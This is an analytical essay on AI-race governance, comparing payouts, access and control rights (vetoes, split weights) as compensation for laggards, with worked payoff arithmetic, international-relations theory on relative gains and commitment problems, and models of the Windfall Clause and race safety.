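# Sharing wealth versus sharing control as compensation for losing an AI race

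## What the loser of an AI race stands to lose, and what can be offered

An AI race is a contest between companies or states to be the first to build very capable artificial intelligence. The leader often has reason to want the parties behind it, the laggards, to stop, because a close rival could overtake it if it slowed down for safety work. It might therefore offer them something in return for stopping. The simplest offer is a payout, meaning money or other income with no say over the AI. A larger concession is a control right, meaning a legal or technical power over how AI is built or used, such as a vote, a veto or a key without which the system will not run. Access to the leader's systems falls between the two. Whether a laggard should accept any of these depends on what it expects to lose by coming second.

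### Why developers and states race

The first company to deploy a new system can capture market share, and the first country can gain leverage over others, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). To be first, companies and countries may take more risk than is good for everyone else.

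Distrust can keep a race going even when both sides would like to slow down. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, writes that Washington may give up a strategic advantage if American developers hold back and China does not. She adds that Beijing has a strong incentive to break a deal if it restrains its own developers but believes American ones are continuing in secret. She was writing just after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for the industry to pace itself.

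A laggard also needs some hope of winning. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, judges that the United States is ahead but China is still close enough to believe it can catch up.

The value of a small lead depends on how fast the technology moves. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles once a year, and the laggard is three months behind. The leader's systems are then about 19% better, and they keep that advantage as long as both sides keep that pace. The gap would widen in an intelligence explosion, which is very fast progress that comes from AI systems improving their own successors. Say the leader reaches the level at which this begins, and its doubling time falls from a year to a month. When the laggard reaches the same level three months later, the leader has doubled its capability three times and is ahead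 by a factor of eight, though its lead in calendar time is still three months. If the leader's doubling time keeps shrinking, the gap will keep growing until something slows the leader down, such as a shortage of chips or the time that physical experiments take.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows whether the real process would look like this. Methods leak, staff change employers, and a laggard can copy or steal. But a laggard has reason to worry about an explosion even if it thinks one unlikely, because the leader might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could overpower all rivals and break its promises with few consequences. New weapons might give it that position, as might defences good enough to protect it from a nuclear strike. A company that loses an ordinary product race can try again with the next product, but a laggard may get no second chance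 once a rival has a decisive strategic advantage. If it sees that coming, it could even decide to attack the leader's data centres while it still can.

### Five things a laggard may fear losing

"Losing the race" covers at least five different losses, and they fall unevenly on companies, great powers and smaller states.

| What the laggard may lose | Company | Great power | Smaller state |
|---|---|---|---|
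| Income | Yes: sales, and the investment that depends on them | Yes, though it can usually bear the loss | Yes: jobs and export earnings |
| Physical security | Hardly: it relies on its home state | Yes: its deterrent may stop working | Depends on who protects it, and from whom |
| Sovereignty | No, though a buyer may swallow it | Mainly if a rival gains a decisive advantage | Yes, even without one |
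| Survival of its values | Sometimes, if it has a founding mission | Yes: its political system | Yes: law, language and custom |
| Independent decision-making | Yes, if a rival supplies its models or chips | Yes | Yes, and often first |

Income is the easiest of the five to quantify. For poorer countries, Dennis and colleagues worry more about work than about missed profits. Many of these countries compete on cheap labour, and AI that replaces labour could erode that advantage while the returns go mostly to the owners of AI capital. They cite a study of American industry which found that where firms installed more robots, productivity rose and the workers' share of income fell.

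Physical security is mainly a concern for great powers. A nuclear-armed state feels safe because no enemy could attack it without facing retaliation. If a rival's AI produced a working missile defence, the state would lose that safety without being attacked, and no sum of money would restore it. Most smaller states never had such a deterrent. Those allied with the winner may end up safer than before, but its small neighbours may not.

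A country can keep its sovereignty but lose its ability to make decisions independently. Sovereignty here means the legal authority to make and enforce rules for a territory. Independent decision-making means being able to use that authority without first considering whether someone else will object. For example, a country's hospitals and tax office might run on a foreign AI system. If its parliament drafts a privacy law and the supplier hints that the service might become hard to maintain, parliament may drop the law, even though it still has all its legal powers. Political philosophers would call this domination, because the supplier's unchecked power to interfere harms the country even if the supplier never uses it.

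Dennis and colleagues expect that leading AI states will be able to extract concessions from other countries, much as countries that control oil or financial infrastructure do now. They also see a more direct loss of sovereignty, because a country without advanced AI may struggle to regulate systems that foreigners build and its own citizens use. Such countries want what they call technological self-determination, a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology in line with its own people's values and interests, without undue outside influence.

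That definition includes values. American governments have presented AI policy as a way to keep the technology from strengthening authoritarian rule, while the Chinese Communist Party puts national sovereignty and social stability first. Wagman doubts that the two will soon agree on privacy, surveillance, censorship or the values that advanced AI should serve. Each can therefore see the other's victory as a defeat for its own way of life, even if losing left it richer. Some companies have a milder version of this worry. OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and people who joined a developer because of such a principle may care a great deal which rival beats it.

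Great powers have all five fears, though losing income is probably the least of them. Companies mostly fear for their income and their independence. Smaller states fear for nearly everything, but few of them have a racing programme that they could offer to stop. Some instead have a place in the supply chain. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States has had to coordinate its chip controls with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

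### What a leader can offer

Dennis and colleagues sort the possible offers into three channels. The leader can share development resources: data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods, and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI). It can share access to finished systems by offering applications, by letting outsiders send requests through an interface to a model on its own machines, or by publishing the model. Or it can share money, for instance as cash transfers, as equity in AI companies or through a global fund.

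*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a summary of the report by Clare, Manning and Dennis, gives examples of sharing resources, access and money. Several states could pool compute, as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN. A company could widen access by charging less in poorer countries. An "AI Growth Bond" could buy shares in developers and pay out the dividends internationally. Sharing resources does the most to help a country that wants its own AI industry, but also the most to spread dangerous capabilities. Access is relatively easy to arrange but open to misuse. Money gives recipients the most choice in how to use it, but Clare and colleagues concede that it may not meet concerns about self-determination and taking part in AI development.

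None of the three channels gives control rights, unless the equity carries votes. The GovAI report recommends that low- and middle-income countries be represented where governments make decisions about AI, but as a next step rather than as one of the things to share.

Michel Justen, who has written on how the United States could use such offers in its own interest, distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing. Benefit sharing gives others gains from AI without significantly changing the balance of power between giver and recipient, while power sharing does change it. Cash, medical technology and monitored access to a model normally count as benefit sharing. His examples of power sharing are offensive military technology, a veto over major decisions about frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with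 a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

The same GovAI channel can share mainly wealth or also share control, depending on the terms. Access, for example, can mean using a model that runs in the leader's own data centre or downloading a model that is open to anyone. The leader can monitor, slow or cut off the first kind of access, but it can never take back a model that has been downloaded. Similarly, a state that is allowed only to run existing models on borrowed chips gains much less power than one that is allowed to train new models on them.

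Justen says that the line between benefit sharing and power sharing is blurred. Financial investment is his standard case of benefit sharing, but a very lucrative payment that the giver cannot revoke starts to look like power sharing, presumably because a state can turn enough money into almost anything else. A "seat at the table" is also hard to classify, because it gives a state a lot of influence if it comes with a real vote but little if it is only an invitation to an ethics working group.

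The distinction between sharing wealth and sharing control matters because of what the leader wants in return. Justen thinks that if Washington asked Beijing to give up its most advanced AI development, a share of the benefits might well not be enough. China could fear that the United States would later break the agreement and keep the technology for itself, leaving China with little to show for having stopped. That fear gives a laggard reason to hold out for a share of control, but the leader has just as much reason to refuse, because anything that protects the laggard against a broken promise also limits what the leader can do.

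### One laggard's choice in numbers

The case for a simple payout is still stronger than it may sound, and some arithmetic makes it clear. Take a laggard that puts its chance of winning at 0.3. Winning is worth 100 to it, losing is worth −50, and racing costs 10 either way. Racing is then worth

0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−50) − 10 = −15.

If the laggard stops, it loses for certain and ends up with −50. Racing is worth −15, so it races. If the leader offers a payout of 40 only to laggards that stop, stopping becomes worth −50 + 40 = −10, which is better than −15, so the laggard stops.

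Dennis and colleagues similarly argue that sharing lowers the perceived cost of losing, and that a state that believes the promise may do better by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a risky winner-takes-all race. To persuade the laggard not to race, the leader must pay more than the expected gain the laggard gives up, minus the cost it saves. This threshold is *p*(*W* − *L*) − *c*, where *p* is the laggard's chance of winning, *W* and *L* are the values of winning and losing, and *c* is the cost of racing. Here it is 0.3 × 150 − 10 = 35.

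The leader can gain from a deal too. Suppose it has the same stakes and a 0.7 chance of winning. A contested race is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) − 10 = 45 to it. If the laggard drops out, the leader wins for certain and has 90 after its own costs, so it would pay up to 45. Any payout between 35 and 45 leaves both better off. That range is 10 wide because the laggard no longer bears its racing cost of 10. The range is wider if racing also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hit both.

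The condition "only to them" matters because paying every loser would also make racing less risky. If every loser received 40, including those that had raced, losing the race would leave the laggard only 10 worse off. Racing would then be worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (−10) − 10 = 13 and stopping would be worth −10, so the laggard would race.

The price also depends heavily on the laggard's chance of winning, *p*. At *p* = 0.5 the leader must pay more than 65, but below about 0.07 the laggard would stop without payment. A state that expects an offer may therefore speed up its AI programme to gain bargaining power, which Justen lists among the risks.

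Compensating a laggard with technology can also backfire. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing narrows the gap and draws in a state that would otherwise have stayed out. In the example, a laggard with a 0.05 chance of winning gets −52.5 from racing and −50 from stopping, so it stays out. If it receives chips or methods that raise its chance to 0.15, racing is worth −37.5, and it has a reason to race unless stopping is now worth more than that.

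The arithmetic doesn't settle whether the laggard would accept money for everything it stands to lose. The −50 combines all five fears. Suppose that 15 of it is lost income, and that money can compensate this laggard only for that part. Then a payout of 40 offsets only 15, stopping is worth −35, and the laggard still races. A company answerable to shareholders might well accept money for the whole 50, but a government afraid for its deterrent or its political system might refuse any amount. Even if the laggard would accept money, it must also care more about its own total than about the size of the leader's lead, and believe that the leader will pay.

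### What was on offer in late 2026

The two most prominent agreements of autumn 2026 offered laggards neither gains nor control. After a summit in Washington in September, the United States and China announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) mention discussing benefits but not sharing them. VOA reports that President Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, and in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls a grand bargain "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The closest thing to a transfer in that article is an exchange of best practices for testing models, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected. The White House Accord on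 Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September, is a voluntary domestic text. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agrees to run internal controls, have them checked by an internal team and an outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge. The companies will also meet to set standards, but none gets a vote over another's models or a share of another's profits. Developments since October have not changed this. Trump and President Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports Bessent's account that they agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Three days before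 the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power.

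## Why a richer loser may still refuse: relative gains and broken promises

A payout of 40 was enough to stop the laggard in the worked example only because it cared about nothing but its own total and trusted the leader to pay. International relations scholars have debated both assumptions for decades, mostly in the context of trade and arms control.

### Who gains more

Realists start from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that could protect them from one another. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which set out the modern version of realism, Kenneth Waltz argued that an insecure state, when offered a deal that would profit both sides, has to ask who will gain more, because the other side might one day use its larger gain against it. Such a state cares about relative gains (what it gets compared with its rival) rather than absolute gains (what it gets itself).

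Joseph Grieco gave the idea a formula. In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) he attacked the liberal institutionalists, who accepted that anarchy makes cooperation harder but thought that international institutions could still help states to achieve it. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, quotes the core of the argument: a state's basic goal in any relationship is to stop others from improving their relative capabilities, and it will turn down large absolute gains to do so. In Grieco's formula, a deal is worth

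*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

to a state, where *V* is its own gain, *W* is its rival's gain and *k* is its sensitivity to the gap between them. If *V* is 10 and *W* is 40, then *U* = 10 − 30*k*, and the state refuses once *k* exceeds 1/3. Grieco held that *k* is always above zero, even between allies. According to the Open University's *China and the USA*, many realists expect the concern to weigh more heavily against a powerful and hostile rival. An offer that satisfied Japan might therefore fail with China.

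Lieshout found two faults in this. Grieco writes that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more, but his formula lets it accept many such deals. With *V* = 25, *W* = 60 and *k* = 0.7, the gap subtracts only 24.5, so the state has a net gain of 0.5 and accepts. The second fault matters more for an AI race. Grieco compared a deal with zero instead of with what would happen without one. A state facing destruction by a common enemy, for example, will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it.

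In the worked example, the alternative to a deal is a race, worth −15 to the laggard and 45 to the leader. A payout of 40 leaves them at −10 and 50, so each gains 5 and the laggard has no gap to resent, however large its *k*. With a payout of 36, the laggard would gain 1 and the leader 9, and the laggard would refuse if its *k* exceeded 1/8. A payout of 44 would reverse those gains, and a leader with a high *k* would object for the same reason. So a concern for relative gains need not prevent a deal, but it narrows the range of acceptable payouts towards an even split of the gains.

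Grieco tested his theory on the Tokyo Round, the world trade talks of 1973 to 1979, which produced codes on non-tariff barriers, meaning rules that obstruct imports without taxing them. According to a World Bank summary, one code was meant to keep governments from using technical standards against imports, and another to give them a uniform way of valuing goods at customs. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), Grieco used previously unreported archival material to study how the United States and the European Community complied with the codes, settled disputes and wrote further rules between 1980 and 1987. He concluded that realism explained their record better than liberal institutionalism did, and that states behaved as "defensive positionalists", which often refuse to join a venture that would benefit everyone because their partners might benefit more.

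If close allies with no prospect of war between them cared this much about relative gains, Washington and Beijing would probably care even more. But a government that turns down an uneven deal may be holding out for better terms rather than worrying that the other side will gain more, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

### When the gap matters

The liberal case relied heavily on the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither cheated. If the same players meet repeatedly, cooperation can benefit them in the long run. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, observes that liberals cannot use such a simple model to dismiss the realist worry, since a realist can rewrite its payoffs as gaps between the players' payoffs. Later work therefore tried to find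 when the gap matters.

Duncan Snidal answered that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, a result he defended in his exchange with Grieco and Powell, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). As a simple illustration (not Snidal's own model), suppose a state gains 10 from a deal, its partner gains 40 and nine bystanders gain nothing. The ten other states have gained 4 on average, so the state has fallen behind its partner but moved ahead of the average. If it cares about the average gap, the deal is worth 10 + 6*k* to it, and a higher *k* now makes the deal more attractive. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal replied with a further proof that did not use them.

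An AI race between the United States and China fits this condition badly. Snidal himself accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states, and the presence of other states may not help much. His reasoning works if a partner's gain is only one of many that a state has to worry about. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could overpower every other state at once, so being ahead of nine other losers would be worth very little. The condition fits smaller states better, as they have many neighbours to compare themselves with and little hope of matching the leader. But Lieshout points out that cooperation is easier in a group small enough for everyone to notice when a member fails to do its part.

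Robert Powell looked instead at what states can do with their gains. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) attributes the concern with relative gains to the constraints states face, whereas earlier writers had attributed it to their preferences. States in his model want only to do well for themselves. But if the losses from war are low enough to make it a real option, a rival can use its larger gain to attack, so a deal that widens the gap becomes dangerous. If the losses are too high, the gap does little harm and the same states can cooperate. Grieco called the model constructive but thought it left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Grieco's own trade study almost requires such sources, since the United States and the European Community were not going to go to war over customs valuation.

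On Powell's account, nuclear weapons should make the United States and China fairly relaxed about each other's gains, because a war would do both too much damage. Powerful AI could change that. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) sets out what it would take for superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work, to give its first developer a decisive military advantage. The jump in military capability would have to be very fast, because otherwise other states could build their own systems and keep rough parity. The AI would also have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. If both happened, the winner could fight a war without suffering unacceptable damage, and Powell's condition for worrying about relative gains would be met. The laggard therefore cannot assume that war will stay as destructive for the winner as it would be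 today, because the technology under negotiation might make it less so.

Forty units of money count the same as forty units of military power in Grieco's formula, but a laggard that fears attack may prefer technology mainly useful for defence. Justen suggests that the United States could offer a competitor narrow AI models designed mainly for defence in return for a halt to certain high-risk development. But he warns that sharing missile defence could upset deterrence.

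Companies cannot turn their gains into force, but one that pulls ahead can still buy up scarce chips, hire away its rival's staff and sell below its rival's costs, so a lagging company may also worry about the gap. Unlike a state, though, a lagging company can sell its shares or shut down, and its owners may not care which developer makes them money.

### A winner can stop paying

Even if the laggard wants only the money and does not care about the gap, it still has to ask why the leader would pay once the race is over. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, notes that states cannot hand ultimate control of their conduct to a higher authority, so they cannot guarantee that they will keep their promises. This creates the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it.

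James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) made the commitment problem one of its main explanations for wars between rational states, and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traced several forms of it to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is about to become much stronger can share what it has now, but it cannot bind itself to share what it will have later. If its rival expects to lose more later than the rising state can hand over now, no offer is good enough, and the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. An AI leader could easily be in this position, because most of the wealth it could promise would come from systems it has not yet built, and those systems might make it too powerful to be forced to share.

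The worked example shows how much the laggard must trust the leader's promise of a payout. If the laggard thinks the 40 will arrive with probability *q*, stopping is worth −50 + 40*q*. Racing is worth −15, so *q* must be at least 0.875 for stopping to be as good. The leader could promise more, but if it means to pay, it has no reason to go above 45. Even at 45, *q* must be at least about 0.78. A laggard that sees a three-in-four chance that the leader will pay will therefore race, even though both would be better off if the laggard stopped and the leader paid.

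Paying part of the money early lowers the required *q*. If the leader hands over 20 at the start and promises the other 20, it falls to 0.75, and with 30 at the start it falls to 0.5. But the laggard might then take the money and carry on in secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then ran a hidden weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. Western intelligence agencies learned its true size only from defectors.

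The usual remedy is repetition, because a state that expects to need its partner again has a reason to keep its word. Suppose the leader still owes 40 and would lose 100 to sanctions if it broke its promise. It will pay as long as it sees more than a 40% chance that the others will be able to impose them. A decisive strategic advantage would bring that chance close to zero. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), Fearon finds that a long future makes agreements easier to sustain but also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms will apply for longer. He thinks this may explain the early Cold War arms competition better than the older theory of cooperation does. An agreement that divided the gains from AI for decades would give the parties the same reason to delay, and the race would go on while they bargained.

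### Control as security for the payment

A control right can work like collateral when the laggard doubts the leader's promise to share wealth. If the laggard holds a veto over the training or use of the leader's next system, the leader cannot stop paying without risking that the laggard will block that system. The laggard could also use the veto to protect itself directly, for example by blocking a system designed to find its nuclear submarines.

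Suppose that the veto cuts the laggard's loss from −50 to −20 and raises *q* to 0.9. Stopping is now worth −20 + 0.9 × 40 = 16, far better than racing at −15. Most of that improvement comes from the smaller loss, because if the veto only raised *q* and left the loss at −50, stopping would be worth −14, barely better than racing. With both effects, a payout of 6 would be enough to get the laggard to stop. The leader would then keep 84 of its 90, compared with 45 from a race, so it should be willing to grant the veto as long as doing so lowers its payoff by less than 39. That reduction could be large, because a laggard with a veto can also block harmless projects or demand a new payment each time it consents.

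All this assumes the veto works when the laggard needs it. A veto that exists only in a treaty depends on courts, or on other states willing to punish a breach, and a leader strong enough to overpower them all could ignore it. A technical veto, such as a kill switch or model weights split between several holders, is harder to ignore, but the leader might copy the system, train a new one without the lock or force the key-holders to comply. If the veto fails, the payments presumably stop too, and the laggard is back at −50. If the veto holds with probability *s*, stopping is worth 16*s* − 50(1 − *s*), which beats racing only if *s* is above about 0.53.

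No veto looks safe against a leader that already has a decisive strategic advantage. A veto is much more likely to hold if it applies earlier, to the training run or deployment that might create the advantage. The laggard can still race, impose sanctions or recruit allies at that stage, so a breach would have consequences for the leader. Early control is therefore worth more than a promise of greater control later. For an early veto to work, the laggard must be able to recognise the dangerous step when it comes and detect any secret project that bypasses the veto.

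Justen lists tools that governments already use to make their promises credible. A state can build a record of keeping smaller promises, or write the commitment into a treaty that its legislature ratifies. An international body can inspect compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear facilities, and the parties can check on each other. They can agree the penalties for a breach in advance and place valuable assets in escrow with a neutral party, which would return them only to those who kept their word. They can also move in small, reversible steps. China, for example, might halt its most advanced AI work without dismantling the programme, so that it could restart if the United States broke the agreement.

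These tools have different weaknesses in an AI race. A good record shows how a state behaved when cheating had consequences, which is poor evidence of what it would do without them. Inspectors can reveal a breach but cannot end it. Escrow is stronger because the leader gives up the asset before it wins. But a leader made very rich by AI might not miss the deposit, and the neutral party holding it would need to be out of the leader's reach. The laggard's threat to restart a paused programme works only while the gap is small, and in an intelligence explosion, a pause of a few months could leave it too far behind for the threat to matter. Justen concedes that the traditional tools may fail against a decisive strategic advantage, and leaves open how any commitment could survive one.

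### Sabotage and pre-emptive attack

Besides racing or accepting, the laggard can take the payout and cheat, steal the leader's model weights, try to organise other states against the leader, or attack the leader's programme. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect great powers to threaten sabotage against any rival project that seems to be heading for dominance. This sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and disruption of chip supplies to missile strikes on data centres and their power plants.

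Katzke and Futerman explain why such an attack could be rational even against a nuclear power. A full-scale war would be as bad for the laggard as losing the race, but a strike on data centres or chip factories might stay limited, since neither side wants a nuclear exchange. The laggard is more likely to use cyber or conventional weapons because they could seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. It would have to attack before the leader finished its system. In their view, a state can race without a serious risk of great-power conflict only if its rivals do not understand the technology's importance, do not know about the project or believe that they can still win. A laggard that agrees to stop racing gives up its hope of winning, so the deal has to give it another reason not to attack.

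*Towards mutually assured cooperation*, a short essay on shared AI development, argues that people will probably know only in hindsight when AI became decisive. This adds to the danger, because a laggard that waits for proof may wait too long, and so has a reason to act early on weak evidence.

The option to attack can raise the payout a laggard demands for stopping. Suppose an attack has an even chance of success. Success leaves neither side with the AI, which is worth 0 to the laggard, and failure leaves the laggard at −50. The attack and any retaliation lower its payoff by a further 10 either way. Attacking is then worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−50) − 10 = −35. The original laggard, with a 0.3 chance of winning, would still prefer to race. But the laggard with only a 0.05 chance, which would otherwise stop unpaid at −50, now does best by attacking. To stop, it wants a payout of more than 15.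 If it thinks the leader has only an even chance of paying, it wants more than 30.

The threat to attack gives the laggard bargaining power only while the expected retaliation is mild. If the penalty for attacking rises from 10 to 25, an attack is worth −50, the same as stopping without compensation, so the laggard has nothing to bargain with. The leader can therefore reduce the compensation it must offer by threatening harsher retaliation or protecting its data centres better. But the laggard would see that it was losing bargaining power and might attack before the new defences were ready.

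Both sides could also agree to stop. Katzke and Futerman describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. In the worked example, the laggard would prefer to stop, since a race that nobody wins is worth 0 to it and racing is worth −15. The leader would give up an expected 45, so it would agree only if it thought the race dangerous enough. If a catastrophe would reduce its payoff by a further 1,000, a 4.5% probability of one would be enough. No payout would then be needed, but each side would still need a way to check that the other had stopped.

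## The Windfall Clause: a promise to share profits

Under the Windfall Clause, an AI developer signs a binding commitment to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to the world economy. Supporters want developers to sign early, while each still looks unlikely to win the race, because a developer that already expects to win has little reason to promise anyone a large share of its profits. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) developed it into a detailed proposal at GovAI in *The Windfall Clause*.

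### What a signatory would owe

The payment works like a progressive income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate it with the following brackets, applied to a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060. They assume world output that year is $268 trillion (both figures are in 2010 dollars).

| Profits as a share of world output | Share owed on profits in that band | Payment by the example firm |
|---|---|---|
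| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 |

The firm owes $488 billion, slightly under 10% of its profits. Each rate applies only within its band, so a signatory never loses by earning more. Even a firm whose profits equalled the whole world's output would give away only 47%. In 2018, Saudi Aramco was the only company with profits above the first threshold. Apple earned about 0.06% of world output and would have owed nothing.

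None of this money is set aside for the developers that lost. The signatory pays a distributor, which spends the money to benefit humanity, so a losing company gains only if it cares about the causes the distributor supports. Losing states might do better, but O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether each country should get the same amount, whether population should count, and whether poorer countries should get more. An earlier version, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), suggests that paying out internationally could make countries compete less fiercely for the benefits of AI. A national tax, by contrast, would mostly help the winner's own country.

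A company might sign the clause to please its staff and customers, or to make governments less likely to seize its assets. Union Minière, for example, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo, made so much money from the atomic bomb programme that it feared nationalisation. In 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money, to spend on social welfare. The governor refused it because he did not want to draw attention to the size of the company's profits.

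### Whether the promise would bind

The clause would be a contract between the developer and the distributor. American courts have traditionally favoured promises to charity, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the courts would enforce this one even if the distributor gave nothing in return. Shareholders might still complain that the directors had given away their money. Delaware, the legal home of many large American corporations, allows "reasonable" donations, and its courts look to the tax rules for guidance, which let a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income.

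A payment under the clause could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They consider a firm with a 1% chance of owing $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounting the payments by 10% a year, they get an expected cost today of $649 million, which is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave in cash.

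But the promise has a low expected cost only because the firm will probably never have to keep it. If the firm's chance of a windfall rose from 1% to 50%, the expected cost would be fifty times as high, and the directors and the courts might reconsider. For this reason O'Keefe and colleagues call the project time-sensitive. It also means that a developer close to winning, the one a laggard most wants to bind, is the least likely to sign.

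Enforcement is harder still, because a firm that owed a large payment would be among the most powerful organisations in the world. It could look for loopholes, or bribe or threaten officials. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving the distributor part-ownership of the firm, or access to any AI that would help the firm win in court. Such access would transfer a little power to protect the payment. Otherwise, as they acknowledge, the clause leaves control of the AI with the developer. Even a version that paid in shares would use non-voting shares.

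### How enmity makes a race more dangerous

Even a promise that pays nothing to rival developers could change how carefully they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of such a race. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

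Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is therefore tempting whenever *s* is above Δ/*e*, so the leader goes no higher than

*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if Δ is larger than *e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, safety is only 0.2 and the race ends in disaster four times out of five. Halving the enmity doubles safety to 0.4, and at an enmity of 0.2 the leader can afford to be completely safe.

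The lead varies from race to race. For two teams with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average disaster risk of 67% when enmity is 1 and 42% when it is 0.5. If the teams know nobody's capabilities, including their own, the risks are 50% and zero respectively. Knowledge can make a race more dangerous because a team that knows it is close behind has a reason to cut corners. *Information Hazards in AI Races*, which presents a later model, adds the opposite effect, that rivals compete less when they learn they are far apart.

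Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technology, agreeing on common aims or merging teams. Paying the loser should also help, since it makes a rival's victory less bad. In the base example, winning was worth 100 and losing −50. If a disaster is worth −200, enmity (*e*) is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and disaster, or 150/300 = 0.5. A payout of 40 to the loser reduces *e* to 110/300, about 0.37. With a lead of 0.2, this raises safety from 0.4 to 0.55.

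That assumes the loser would accept money for everything it has lost. If money can replace only the 15 units of lost income, *e* falls to 0.45 and safety rises only to 0.44, however much the winner pays. The rest of the enmity concerns security, sovereignty and the other things that winning would have brought. A government might prefer a disaster to its rival's victory, which would put its enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention that case but leave it out of their model, although it may matter most between hostile great powers.

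### What a profit pledge adds to the model

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, put a pledge into this race. The winner donates a share *τ* of its prize to good causes. Each firm has a "donation enmity" *d*, which measures how bad it finds the donation on the same scale as *e*. At *d* = 0 it values donated money as much as its own, and at *d* = 1 it thinks the donation no better than a disaster. Winner and losers value the donated part equally, so they have only the rest to fight over. Effective enmity falls to

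*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

The pledge takes effect only if every competitor signs. Bova and colleagues borrow this condition from assurance contracts, in which nobody has to contribute until enough others have agreed to. The condition protects signatories from a rival that refuses to join, but it also lets any one competitor block the scheme by refusing.

In the middling case, with two firms and an enmity of 0.5, both firms do better by pledging the entire prize than by pledging nothing, as long as *d* is no higher than about 0.4. They give up profits but avoid a disaster that would have left them with nothing. Pledging becomes more attractive as the race gets more dangerous, whether because more firms enter, enmity grows or cutting corners gives a bigger advantage. With enough competitors, firms will sign even if they value the donations less than a rival's victory.

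Firms that already know their positions need only a smaller pledge. Without a pledge, the leader with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 had a safety level of 0.4. If *d* is 0.4, a pledge of 71% lowers effective enmity to 0.2, so the leader can choose full safety. It then values the outcome at 0.71, up from 0.4.

The pledge fails if firms dislike the causes too much. In this example, no pledge leaves the leader better off once *d* exceeds about 0.71. A leader also gains nothing from signing if it is so far ahead that it would have been fully safe anyway.

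The brackets O'Keefe and colleagues proposed are far too low to have this effect. Their $5 trillion firm gives away about 10% of its profits. In Bova and colleagues' formula, that lowers enmity from 0.5 to 0.47 and raises safety from 0.4 to 0.43. Even the theoretical maximum of 47% is well below the 71% that the example needs. A clause written to make the race safe would have to take most of the winner's profits, which would make it much harder to persuade a company's directors to sign.

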